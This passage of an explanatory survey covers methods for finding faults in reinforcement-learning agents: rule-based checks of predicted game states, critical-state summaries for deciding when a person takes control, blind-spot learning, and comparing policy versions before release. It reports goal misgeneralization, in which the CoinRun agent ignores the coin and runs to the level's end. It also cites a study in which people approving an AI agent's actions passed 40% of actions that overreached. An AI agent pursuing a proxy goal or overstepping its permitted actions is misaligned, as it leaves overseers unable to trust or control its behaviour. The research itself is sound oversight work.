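Early rounds were no use to the experts, because nearly every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. They had more success looking at the moments just before the agent's estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped, and at decisions where the estimates varied a lot between purchases. Variation between purchases resembles state importance, whereas a sudden drop marks a moment when events turned out worse than the agent had predicted, so it can lead a reviewer to a danger the agent had missed.

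| Prediction in the tree | Reason to think it wrong |
|---|---|
| A badly damaged base regains health | Damage is permanent |
| The enemy has two immortals | It has no building that produces them |
| Purchases in the top lane change the number of marines in the bottom lane | The lanes are independent |
| The agent still has a chance of winning after losing a base | The game would be over |
| Two almost identical plans lead to the destruction of different enemy bases | Such a small change should not matter so much |

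Four of these predictions break a rule of the game, so the experts could be certain they were errors. The flipped forecast in the last row is only implausible, but the experts had good reason to suspect it.

To see how common the health error was, they then wrote a script that checked every state in every tree from six of the lost games. In four of them, shortly before losing, the agent had predicted that a base would regain health, sometimes by more than 10%. The script didn't check any games the agent won, so the result doesn't show that the error caused the losses. Lam and colleagues suspect that because the agent usually won, it had too little practice with badly damaged bases, but they didn't retrain it to test this.

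### Rules that search every prediction

A follow-up turned that script into a general method. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, adapted a checklist approach that researchers had developed for testing language software. The reviewer writes a rule describing something that should never, or almost never, appear in the agent's predictions. The program turns the rule into a database query and highlights every match in the search trees. There are three kinds of rule:

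- A state rule looks at one predicted state, for example to find soldiers without a building that could have produced them.
- A transition rule compares a state with the one predicted to follow it, for example to find a base that gains health.
- A symmetry rule changes the situation in a way that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the two lanes, and checks that the prediction changes to match.

The health rule for the enemy's top base looks like this:

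predicted health − current health > 5

A base has 2,000 points of health, so the margin of 5 excludes tiny errors. The agent's developers applied this and other rules to one lost game, in which the agent made 29 decisions and predicted 103,520 transitions.

| Error | Matches | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy's top base gains health | 26,540 | All decisions but a few, and none in the first two |
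| Enemy's base loses health though the agent has no buildings | 6,311 | First five decisions |
| Agent's own top base gains health | 2,403 | Five decisions |
| Immortals without a building | 663 | Three decisions, mostly the last |
| Banelings without a building | 2 | One decision |

This agent won 80% to 90% of its games against other trained agents, so its win rate would not have revealed that about a quarter of its predictions here showed the enemy's base healing. The developers also used the counts to look for causes. Banelings are cheaper than immortals and the agent buys them more often, so the gap between 2 matches and 663 suggests that it had too little experience with immortals.

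However, the counts are easy to overinterpret because they are counts of predictions, and one defect in a network can produce thousands of bad ones. Many of these bad predictions may also have been harmless because they belonged to plans the agent would have rejected anyway.

Lam and colleagues also tested the method on seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the game or the agent. After a 30-minute tutorial, the students had about an hour and a half to write as many rules as they could, and they wrote 126. The research team judged that 98 were sound, meaning that any match is definitely an error. Another 12 described situations that are only suspicious, and 16 were based on a misunderstanding of the game.

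More than half of the 110 usable rules concerned cause and effect, and about two-thirds were not adapted from examples the students had seen. One student wrote that an agent whose top base has no health left should have no chance of winning in that lane. The agent broke this rule, which surprised the researchers. Their own rules had included a similar check, so they were surprised more by the agent's behaviour than by the rule.

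Newcomers can evidently write good tests for an agent within two hours. But a sound rule doesn't necessarily expose a flaw, since the agent may obey it, and the paper doesn't report how many separate flaws the 126 rules exposed. About one rule in eight would have raised false alarms. The study also had no comparison group that inspected the trees without rules.

### Players without AI training

The five experts in the 2021 study had built the system they were inspecting. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, gave search trees from the same game to 65 people who had played strategy games but had never studied AI. The researchers used scripts and manual checks to compile an answer key of ten actual errors by the agent, although they exaggerated some that pilot participants had struggled to see.

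All participants knew that the agent would lose, and they examined two decisions containing five errors each. The interface showed only 5 of the agent's 20 possible purchases, chosen so that all the errors were visible. About half the participants worked however they liked. The rest followed a review procedure based on US Army debriefings. They said what the agent had done, why, and what they would change, then worked through the tree one row at a time.

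| | Structured review (33 people) | Free inspection (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real errors | 18% | 12% |

The structured procedure clearly helped, although the people using it spent longer on the task. They still missed more than three-quarters of the errors, and most of the problems they reported were not on the answer key. Some of those extra reports may be due to the instructions, under which anything people considered a problem counted as one.

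These participants could not write rules, so the experiment doesn't test the checklist method. It does suggest that people can miss a faulty prediction even when it is on the screen. A person reading thousands of numbers can easily overlook a case of rising health, but a script that looks for it finds every one. People seem more useful for noticing the first example and working out which rule it breaks, after which the script can apply that rule to every new game.

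### Deciding what the search can find

Before a reviewer can search, someone must define the predicates or rules, a step that a ranked summary mostly avoids. Amitai and colleagues ran several rounds of pilot studies to choose theirs. They first let people type anything, but requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" were too vague for the program. The checklist method needs an agent whose internal states people can read, such as counts of soldiers and buildings. It can't be used on agents like MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that plans with a learned representation.

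The choice of predicates also limits which faults anyone can find. People in the first *ASQ-IT* study wanted to see how the car dealt with emergency vehicles, but the menus had no option for that. If the recordings included ambulances and someone had thought to define a predicate for them, a reviewer could find the ambulance blind spot with one query, even if the agent gave the situation little importance.

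Later work has made parts of this easier. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn ordinary questions about a policy into calls to explanation tools. With GPT-4.1, now an old model, the system chose the right kind of tool 96.7% of the time for an agent controlling water levels in four tanks. But it explains individual decisions and doesn't search recordings for patterns of behaviour. *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (2026) proposes a common set of driving predicates, computed from measured positions and movements, for use across different datasets. If such a set works well, developers of driving agents won't each have to define predicates from scratch.

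The same drawback arises when people review language-model agents, whose records can run to millions of words. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a tool in which the reviewer defines categories of behaviour for a family of tests, and language models then label each part of a run. They warn that analysts have many free choices, including which model does the labelling, how to word the categories and how much text to label at once. Each choice may look reasonable, but together they can produce findings that nobody else can reproduce. The tool therefore stores the definitions with the results, and reviewers can rename the categories without changing the definitions to check whether the labels change.

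## Unfamiliar situations and the decision to step in

A search tool, however good, can only search recordings. If the agent never met the situation that triggers a fault, no ranking or query can find a clip of that fault.

Recording more trips helps reveal rare faults. Car B from the first section hits a pedestrian on one trip in 100. Fifty recorded trips have a 61% chance of containing no such accident (0.99⁵⁰), and 300 trips have only a 5% chance. But if the simulator contains no ambulances, recording more trips will never show one.

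Suppose two policies take the same action in every state that comes up during recording and differ only elsewhere. Their recordings look alike, so any method of choosing clips from them gives the same summary for both. A viewer can't tell from the summary which policy is faulty. At best, she can notice something that never varies in the recordings and ask what would happen if it did.

### The agent that ran past the coin

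Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this kind of fault in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

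This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. The traffic-light controller failed because of its reward function, whereas this agent failed because "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level.

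The formal definition compares two explanations of a run τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible policies d that have no goal

Here η is the weight given to each possibility in advance. Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low but the first explanation fits better. On a small grid, Langosco and colleagues calculated a 99.99% probability that the behaviour was goal-directed for a path to the place where the goal used to be, the same as for a path to the real goal. For a path that got stuck, the probability was 7%. Purposeful behaviour in a clip is therefore no evidence that the agent is pursuing the right goal.

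Failures like the one with the coin occurred in other tasks too. A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going there after the cheese had moved. Another mouse, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

The CoinRun agent's value estimates did not signal the problem either. Its training method uses one network to choose actions and another to estimate the value of each state. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no significant difference, while the end of the level always had a high value. Choosing clips by value would therefore not favour the moment when the agent passes the coin.

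The two networks had learned different wrong goals. The estimated value was highest just in front of the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. A caption naming the state with the highest estimated value might have helped viewers of the frog that feared water, but it would have been misleading here.

Anyone who knows the aim of the game could probably see the fault in a single clip with the coin halfway along the level, but someone has to think of moving the coin first. Varying the coin's position during training largely prevents the fault. Random positions in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025)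 describes training methods that seek out situations where the true goal and its stand-in require different behaviour, and a reviewer would want to see clips of those same situations.

People can also read the policy itself if it is simple enough. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that had to avoid lava and reach a goal, which both stayed in the same place throughout training. The policy was a decision tree, and reading it was enough to see that the agent hadn't learned the general task. The agent got stuck in tests with the goal and lava moved, which confirmed this, though Langosco and colleagues would count getting stuck as a capability failure. Most learned policies are much too large to read.

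### Filming the agent where it wouldn't go by itself

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tried to create the missing recordings. Their method uses a second policy, which they call the exploratory policy, to steer the agent somewhere new:

1. The agent acts normally in the training environment, and the program pauses it at a random moment.
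2. The exploratory policy takes over for a fixed number of steps and moves the agent to a state it doesn't usually visit.
3. The agent takes back control and acts alone for the rest of the run.
4. Viewers watch what it does from that point on.

The program could simply place the agent in a random state, but many random states are impossible to reach, and clips of them would be uninformative. Steering guarantees that the agent could get there. Ideally, the new starting states would be distributed like those the agent will meet in use:

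p_explore(s₀) ≈ p_test(s₀)

Nobody knows in advance which conditions the policy will face, so Frost and colleagues aimed to cover all reachable states equally. A developer who knows more about the likely conditions could favour particular states.

They tested the idea on a grid of four connected rooms, where an agent has to reach a goal. The grid was simple enough for them to program the exploratory policy by hand instead of training it. Online participants watched ten videos of the agent. One group saw random runs from the usual starting room. A second saw runs that also started there and included the states where the agent was most certain of its action. The third saw runs that started from the new states.

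In the first task, participants saw the beginning of a run from a different room, followed by three possible continuations. One showed what the agent really did, which was usually to fail. The other two came from policies the researchers wrote, one that always succeeded and one that failed in a visibly different way. In the second task, participants saw a starting state and predicted whether the agent would reach the goal.

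| Videos | Picked the real continuation | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Most certain states | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| New starting states | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |

The improvement on the first task was statistically significant, but guessing would be right 33% of the time. The people who saw new states had therefore learned little about how the agent fails, and their advantage came from the other two groups doing far worse than chance. Those groups had watched an agent that usually succeeded, and they probably chose the continuation in which it succeeded again. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

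That assumption did less harm on the second task, which may be why the groups hardly differed there. That task used two agents, each able to succeed from only one of the four rooms, and all the ordinary videos started in the room where the first agent succeeds and the second fails. Someone who expected each agent to keep doing what it did in the videos would be wrong about the first agent in three of the four rooms but right about the second in three. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, a person who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%, more than any of the groups. The samples were also too small to detect a difference of five or six points.

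The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. None of the videos from the usual room showed the agent in the room where the first task tested it, so those viewers had no basis for judging how it would behave there. Frost and colleagues suggest that developers with time to study the agent might get more from the new videos than online workers did. In *Explaining robot policies*, Watkins, Huang and colleagues (2021) later presented the two approaches as complementary, using critical states for environments with many possible states and exploratory states when conditions change after training.

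Frost and colleagues also acknowledge that steering can't reach a state that doesn't exist in the training environment. An exploratory policy can move the CoinRun character around the level, but it can't move the coin, and it can't find an ambulance in the driving simulator because there isn't one. To test such states, someone has to change the environment or use a program that searches for conditions in which the agent fails.

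### Critical states and the choice to take over

A person supervising the agent in use doesn't need to find every flaw beforehand, as long as she knows when to take control. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) proposed preparing her by showing what the agent does in the states where its choice matters most.

They give two ways to find these critical states, each with a threshold t:

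entropy of π(· | s) < t

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

Entropy is the evenness score from the Frogger study without the division by ln N. If the car brakes for the pedestrian 99% of the time, the entropy is 0.06. If, on a clear road, it drives on 55% of the time and brakes 45% of the time, the entropy is 0.69. Low entropy identifies critical states only if the agent acts randomly when little is at stake, so Huang and colleagues used a training method that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. An agent trained without this bonus may choose the same action every time even when the choice hardly matters, which would make every state look critical.

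The second formula gives 9 − (−18) = 27 for the pedestrian and 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 for the clear road. It is looser than the definition in the first section because the pedestrian state still scores about 18 if the car can also swerve, even though it then has two good actions. Huang and colleagues found this formula more reliable in practice.

The first experiment used Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. The 72 participants first said whether it was critical to take a particular action in each of six game states. They agreed that only two were critical, both with the ball about to reach the paddle. They then learned about a policy and said whether they would take control from it in each of the same six states.

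Most participants saw one of several sets of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand. One set was correct. The others contained a wrong action, lacked an important state, or included a state that wasn't critical. A comparison group was told only that "this policy wins in 95% of cases".

People who saw the wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help than people who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001 for all three). They also took control significantly more often in one of the two critical states and in a third, slightly critical state. The missing state had no significant effect on ratings. People who saw a set with a missing or needless state tended to take control more often, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

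Many people also stepped in unnecessarily. Almost half of those who saw the correct set, which showed the policy acting properly in similar positions, still took control in a critical state.

The second experiment used two trained policies for steering a car past slower traffic. One, trained for 10,000 iterations, crashed about once every 700 steps. The other, trained for 3,000, crashed about once every 640 steps, but it failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw both policies, either in ten critical states per policy, in random states, or in a one-minute recording. To avoid near-duplicates, the program sorted the most critical tenth of the states into ten groups and showed the most critical state from each.

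Only people who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one. They also tended to trust the worse policy less, but that difference was not significant. The analysis pooled seven traffic situations, so it shows that they could tell the policies apart but does not show whether they stepped in where the worse one would fail. They also took control from both policies less often than the other groups did, which is good if a policy is sound but risky if it has a hidden fault.

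### What happens if the agent is confidently wrong?

According to Huang and colleagues, the supervisor can leave the agent alone in a state she doesn't think is critical. In a state she does think is critical, she should trust the agent if she has seen it handle that state properly, and take over at once if the state wasn't among the agent's critical states.

This works well for one kind of confident mistake. Suppose the car's Q-values in the pedestrian state were reversed, with 9 for driving on and −45 for braking. The score would still be 27, so the summary would include the state, and the viewer would see the car fail to brake. The Pong results suggest that she would object. However, the agent must meet a pedestrian while the program is recording.

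The ambulance case is harder because the state doesn't count as critical. The driver's only warning is that the summary doesn't include ambulances, and people barely reacted to a missing state even in a game as simple as Pong. A driver who has seen the car handle ten kinds of traffic sensibly may also decide that an ambulance is similar enough to them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that viewers must generalise correctly from the examples to spot a missing state.

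They also ask whether to trust a policy that performs well in training but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect not, because it probably won't handle unfamiliar situations well. This seems right, but sensible critical states don't show that a policy can be trusted. The CoinRun agent's critical states might well be sensible jumps over enemies, and a reviewer could approve every one of them without discovering that the agent hasn't learned to seek the coin.

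### A summary for the person with the off switch

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, make the decision to step in part of the formal problem. They extend the Markov decision process with the agent's policy, the human's policy, a cost c and a length h. At any step, the human can terminate the agent's control, which incurs the cost c, and act in its place for h steps. The aim is to maximise the total reward minus these costs.

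Suppose c is 5 and the car would drive on at the crossing, where the human would brake. Driving on there is worth −45 and braking is worth 9, so taking over gains 54 − 5 = 49 points. On a clear road, where the human and the car would both drive on, taking over loses 5 points. The human therefore needs to know where the agent's actions are much worse than her own, and she learns this beforehand from a summary.

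Menkes and colleagues propose three ways to score a possible summary. The first two train groups of networks on the summary's episodes and check how well they recover the agent's Q-values. The third, the only one they tested on people in the takeover task, trains a simple classifier f to imitate the agent and checks its predictions on other recorded states:

score = average of log P_f(a | s)

If the classifier gives the agent's real action a probability of 0.9 on average, the score is about −0.11, and at 0.5 it is −0.69. Trying every possible set of episodes would take too long, so a genetic algorithm starts with random sets, keeps those with good scores, and makes new sets by combining episodes from pairs of them.

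Menkes and colleagues argue that a summary meant to help someone decide whether to take over shouldn't try to reproduce the whole policy, since pointless lane changes on an empty road don't matter to that decision. This conflicts somewhat with the third score, which gives predicting those lane changes as much weight as predicting anything else.

The experiment used a motorway-driving agent with a planted fault. The agent drove well in three of the four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. The 160 participants saw a five-episode summary with either a high or a low score. They then answered ten questions. Each question showed two scenes paused partway through, and participants chose the one in which they would take control. In five questions, the agent was about to act badly in one scene. The other five had no clear answer and didn't count.

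People who saw the high-scoring summary did better than those who saw a deliberately poor one (p = 0.02) and were more likely to identify the left lane as the place to step in. This doesn't show an advantage over random clips or HIGHLIGHTS. The task comes closer to locating a fault than choosing between two agents does, but participants didn't have to say what was wrong. They had to take over in one of the two scenes, so guessing would be right half the time and they couldn't choose to leave a sound agent alone. The cost c played no part.

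In an earlier pilot, participants had to recognise the summarised agent among others that behaved differently. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to pick an agent that collided, regardless of its speed or lane changes. Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants also responded differently after seeing a crash. A supervisor who sees a crash clip may therefore step in more often without learning when to do so.

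People who are shown a bad action at the moment of decision may still fail to stop it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that 34 people who were asked to approve an AI agent's actions one at a time let through 96 (40%) of the 238 actions that went beyond what it should do. They were judging permission requests rather than videos, and they had no summary of the agent's behaviour.

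### Learning blind spots from corrections

Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who formally defined blind spots in 2018, propose that the agent ask for help instead of relying on the supervisor to notice a problem. A person helps the agent in the real world for a limited time, and a program learns from this help to predict where the agent's blind spots are. The person can either demonstrate the task or watch the agent and correct it whenever it does something unacceptable.

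The program can't recognise ambulances any better than the agent can, so it relies on features the agent perceives, such as a vehicle's size and colour, that tend to occur with the problem. A car might learn to ask for help near any large white vehicle, which would include ambulances but also lead to some unnecessary requests.

One test used a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. The agent had learned to fly high. The "real" version of the game added copper pipes, near which flying high is heavily penalised, but the agent couldn't tell copper from steel. These are the results with an overseer who objected only to serious mistakes:

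| How the program learned when to ask | Reward | Share of decisions where it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, with every difference from the expert treated as a warning | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, with the expert reviewing those differences | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

The agent did worse with the expert's review than when it never asked for help. The expert flies low well before a copper pipe. At that point the agent's choice is still acceptable, so the review marks the state as safe, and the agent continues into a danger that never appeared in the demonstrations. An expert's good runs, like the agent's own recordings, leave out such dangers. Corrections are more useful because the agent gets close to the danger before the overseer stops it.

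In these experiments, however, the overseer was a program rather than a person. It had learned the "real" version of the game and knew the value of every action. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, allowed for an imperfect expert and found that imperfect demonstrations could even help because they covered more varied situations. They left tests with real people to future work, where they expected slow reflexes to be a problem because a late correction may make the learning program link the correction to the wrong action.

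People also have blind spots. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driver who recognises ambulances but isn't comfortable around large trucks, paired with a car that has the opposite problem. The method estimates the probability that each is in a blind spot and gives control to whichever has the lower probability. In simulated driving, this came close to the best possible division of control. The human was again a program, and the method doesn't cover situations that both get wrong.

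The same experiment shows why an agent shouldn't ask for help whenever something looks unfamiliar. The trees were green in the simulator and red in the "real" world. A version of the program that used every available feature treated red trees as a sign of a blind spot and never let the agent drive. The full method first identified which features affected the human's actions and learned to ignore the trees.

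Later researchers have worked with real operators, but mainly to improve the policy. In *MILE* (2025), people supervised a robot and could take over at any time. The researchers retrained the policy on five of these runs at a time, and most participants rated the method as adequate. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) describes a similar cycle for tasks such as scooping rice. The operator steps in when failure looks likely, and the correction becomes training data. An operator can fix a fault this way without working out what kind of situation causes it, but she has to see the failure coming.

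## Comparing two versions of a policy before release

After a policy is retrained on an operator's corrections, the developer has to decide whether the new version is safe to release in place of the old one. Developers usually run both versions many times and compare their average scores. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) treats this comparison as a statistical test that starts by assuming the new policy is no better than the old one.

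Trials are expensive when the policy controls a real robot. Researchers often manage only 10 to 60 per evaluation, according to Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*. Their own test lets the developer stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It keeps a running total X, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

X ← X × [1 + ξ (r_new − r_old)]

Here r_new and r_old are the two versions' scores, from 0 to 1, and ξ sets how much each pair of trials counts. The new version is judged better once X reaches 20, which limits the risk of a false verdict to 5%. If ξ stayed at 0.5, and the new version always scored 0.9 and the old one 0.5, X would grow by a fifth with each pair and pass 20 after 17 pairs. On existing evaluation data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number of trials in advance.

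But a better average doesn't make the new version safe. If car B from the first section earned 102 points instead of 100 on its good trips, its average would be about 92. With enough trials, a test of averages would then rank it above car A, although it would still hit a pedestrian on one trip in 100.

New errors are also a problem for people who have learned where the old version goes wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) calls an update compatible if it introduces no new errors. For example, if an AI adviser used to be wrong about blue squares, an update that is wrong only about small blue squares is compatible. In the paper's user studies, incompatible updates made people and the adviser perform worse together, even though the adviser had become more accurate.

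### Why separate summaries can look alike

A reviewer who watches a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each version may miss differences between them, because two competent versions will probably rate the same states as most important and take the same action in them, as Amitai and Amir point out. For example, if two versions of a driving policy both rate a pedestrian on the crossing as the most important situation and both brake, their summaries will look the same even if they change lanes differently. If the summaries show different situations, the reviewer can't tell what either version would have done in the situations shown for the other.

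Even closely related versions can differ in many states. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often an agent's preferred action changes during training on Atari games. In a typical run, a single learning update changed it in about 10% of states, and still in about 5% late in training, when performance was no longer changing. More than 50 practitioners had estimated how many updates a 10% change would take, and their median answer was 1,000.

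Two versions one update apart that disagree on 5% of steps would disagree about 50 times in a 1,000-step episode. Many of those disagreements probably don't affect the result, so a program has to pick out the ones worth watching.

### Letting both versions play on

Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for states where the two policies choose different actions. It needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

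1. One version, the leader, controls the agent. At every step, the program also looks up the action the other version would choose.
2. When the two actions differ, the program saves the state and lets the other version act alone for a few steps (5 in Frogger, 10 in a motorway simulator).
3. The program returns to the saved state, and the leader continues until the next disagreement.
4. After ten episodes, the versions swap roles and the process starts again. This matters because the leader determines which situations come up.
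5. The program scores the disagreements and keeps the top five for each leader. It skips any that overlap too much with a clip it has already chosen, or in which the two versions are back in the same state just before the end.

Each clip shows both versions at once, with the disagreement in the middle.

The score compares the states that the two versions reach after going their separate ways. Their Q-values may be on different scales, so the program first rescales each version's values to run from 0 to 1:

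Q′ = (Q − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

If a version's Q-values range from −100 to 100, a Q-value of 40 becomes 0.7. The value V of a state is its highest rescaled Q-value according to one version plus its highest according to the other. The score is then

importance = |V(state the leader reaches) − V(state the other version reaches)|

### A worked example with two disagreements

Suppose the old and new versions of a driving policy disagree in two states. In the first, a slow lorry is ahead, and the old version passes it on the left while the new one passes on the right. In the second, the car in front brakes. The old version brakes too, but the new one changes lanes and ends up boxed in. The values below are invented, and each sum is the old version's value plus the new version's.

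| | Slow lorry | Car in front brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the state the old version reaches | 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60 | 0.70 + 0.75 = 1.45 |
| Value of the state the new version reaches | 0.80 + 0.75 = 1.55 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Importance | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If the summary has room for only one clip, it shows the braking car. This is the right choice because both cars get past the lorry safely.

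In an earlier version of the paper, Amitai and Amir also described a score that uses only the moment of disagreement. It measures how much higher each version rates its own action than the other's. Suppose that, at the lorry, the old version rates left at 0.8 and right at 0.2, while the new one rates them at 0.3 and 0.7. With only two possible actions, the score is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. If the ratings are closer when the car in front brakes, say 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.45 to 0.55, the score there is only 0.3, so the summary shows the harmless lorry instead. Amitai and Amir preferred to compare the later states because two versions can each rate the other's choice as poor and still end up in the same place.

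The formula doesn't account for which version did better, so any of the five places can go to an improvement or a deterioration. A developer who mainly wants to know what an update has broken could keep the sign of the difference and show only the cases where the new version ends up worse off. Amitai and Amir did not test this.

### Better at picking a winner, mixed at showing differences

Amitai and Amir's first experiment used three Frogger agents:

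| Agent | Training games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,000 | 110,000 |
| Limited vision (poorer at detecting cars) | 2,000 | 55,000 |
| Mid-range | 1,000 | 50,000 |

The 74 online participants had to choose which agent played better in each of the three pairs. One group watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS video for each agent, and the other watched two DISAGREEMENTS videos, one with each agent as leader.

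DISAGREEMENTS led to significantly more correct choices for every pair, though the evidence was weakest for the pair without the expert (p = 0.018).

Part of the gain came from how badly HIGHLIGHTS did. Its summary of the expert included a clip of the frog jumping back and forth between logs, and people described the expert as "very indecisive". With DISAGREEMENTS, participants could compare two routes from the same spot. One explained a choice by saying they "preferred the path" the expert took.

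The limited-vision agent had something like a planted fault, but nobody asked participants what was wrong with it. The experiment therefore shows that people got better at picking the stronger agent, but they could have done this without noticing that the weaker one had trouble detecting cars.

In the second experiment, people compared the behaviour of three motorway drivers instead of their skill. One driver earned reward for speed and a clear lane ahead, one for keeping its distance from nearby vehicles, and one for speed and staying in the rightmost lane. Using both kinds of summary, 45 people judged which driver in each of two pairs showed more of a given trait.

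People did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS when comparing the right-lane driver with the distance-keeping one (p = 0.014). However, Amitai and Amir attribute most of this difference to HIGHLIGHTS happening to show the distance-keeping driver only in the rightmost lane.

DISAGREEMENTS did no better than HIGHLIGHTS when people compared the clear-lane driver with the right-lane driver. On one of the two questions it did worse, though not significantly (p = 0.187). In some clips, the clear-lane driver had no other vehicles in its lane, so it could drive faster than the right-lane driver. People took this as a sign that it gave less priority to keeping its distance.

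Amitai and Amir conclude that their method is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task, but a non-significant difference among 45 people is weak evidence of that. Clips chosen because two agents differ may also give a poor idea of how either one usually drives. Participants did not clearly prefer either method, and their confidence did not differ significantly between the two in either experiment.

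### Did the feedback help?

Amitai and Amir compared agents that had trained separately. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied the decision to accept an update. They recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280. The agent moved around a grid, earning 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step.

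In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent on one board and corrected the actions they disagreed with. The program then proposed a replacement from a bank of six policies trained in advance, choosing the available one that agreed most with all the corrections so far. Most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. The groups differed in which board they saw:

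| Group | Board in the demonstration | People |
|---|---|---|
| Salient contrast | The one with the largest score difference between the policies | 73 |
| Same board | The one the participant had just corrected | 62 |
| Random board | One of 18 boards, picked at random | 76 |
| Control | None, and the new policy took over automatically | 69 |

A choice counted as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over all 18 boards. The salient-contrast group made significantly more correct choices than any other group. Its advantage was greatest for harmful updates, which it judged correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board again and 50% expected from guessing.

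People who saw the same board were better at judging whether the policy had improved on that board. They also agreed more strongly that the explanations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55 out of 7). A developer who relied on these ratings would choose the same-board demonstration, even though it let more bad updates through.

Solomon and colleagues think that people tend to assume feedback always improves an agent, and that salient contrasts counteract this assumption. Participants had been willing to accept harmful updates despite an explicit warning that an update could make the agent worse. But nobody asked participants what they assumed, and the demonstration on the same board may have misled them, because an update can help on the board where someone gave corrections and do harm elsewhere. In the control group, updates improved the agent's score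 on the corrected board 74% of the time, but improved its average score over all boards only 65% of the time.

After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent would play for a bonus. The salient-contrast group chose the agent most often, though only the difference from the random-board group was significant. Trusting the agent more is useful only if the agent is good enough. In the salient-contrast group, participants who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't, while the other groups showed no such difference. The salient-contrast group also rated its agents higher than the same-board group did, at 3.64 against 3.13, where 4 meant as good as the participant.

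This is better evidence about release decisions than the Frogger experiment, because people had to reject versions that were worse. But even with the best demonstration, they accepted more than a quarter of the harmful updates, and they didn't have to say what had gone wrong.

The largest difference can also mislead the viewer about which version is better. Suppose an update lowers the agent's score by half a point on 17 of 18 boards and raises it by 5 points on the other. The average falls by about 0.2 points, but the demonstration shows the one board where the agent improved. Also showing the number of boards on which each version did better would help the viewer notice this.

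### Choosing the yardstick

Solomon and colleagues selected boards using the true scoring rule, so mistakes in the agents' own estimates didn't affect the choice. But anyone who has that rule can calculate which version is better without a human viewer. The demonstrations would be more useful where the rule is incomplete and a viewer might notice something it leaves out, but a program that relies on an incomplete rule may pick the wrong moments to show.

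DISAGREEMENTS doesn't need the true rule, but errors in either version's Q-values can distort its importance scores. Suppose the new version of a car's policy makes a risky move where the old one stays safe, and both versions value the safe state at 0.8. If the old version values the risky state at 0.2 and the new one values it at 0.8, the importance is the difference between the two states' summed values, 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6. If both versions wrongly value the risky state at 0.8, the importance is zero. The score also misses any harm that appears only after the last step it compares.

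Rescaling can also distort the score. In the braking example, the new version gave the two later states values of 0.75 and 0.30. On a scale from −10 to 10, these correspond to Q-values of 5 and −4. One stray Q-value of −1,000, perhaps for an action the agent rarely tried in training, would change them to about 0.995 and 0.986. These are so close that the new version's values would barely affect the ranking.

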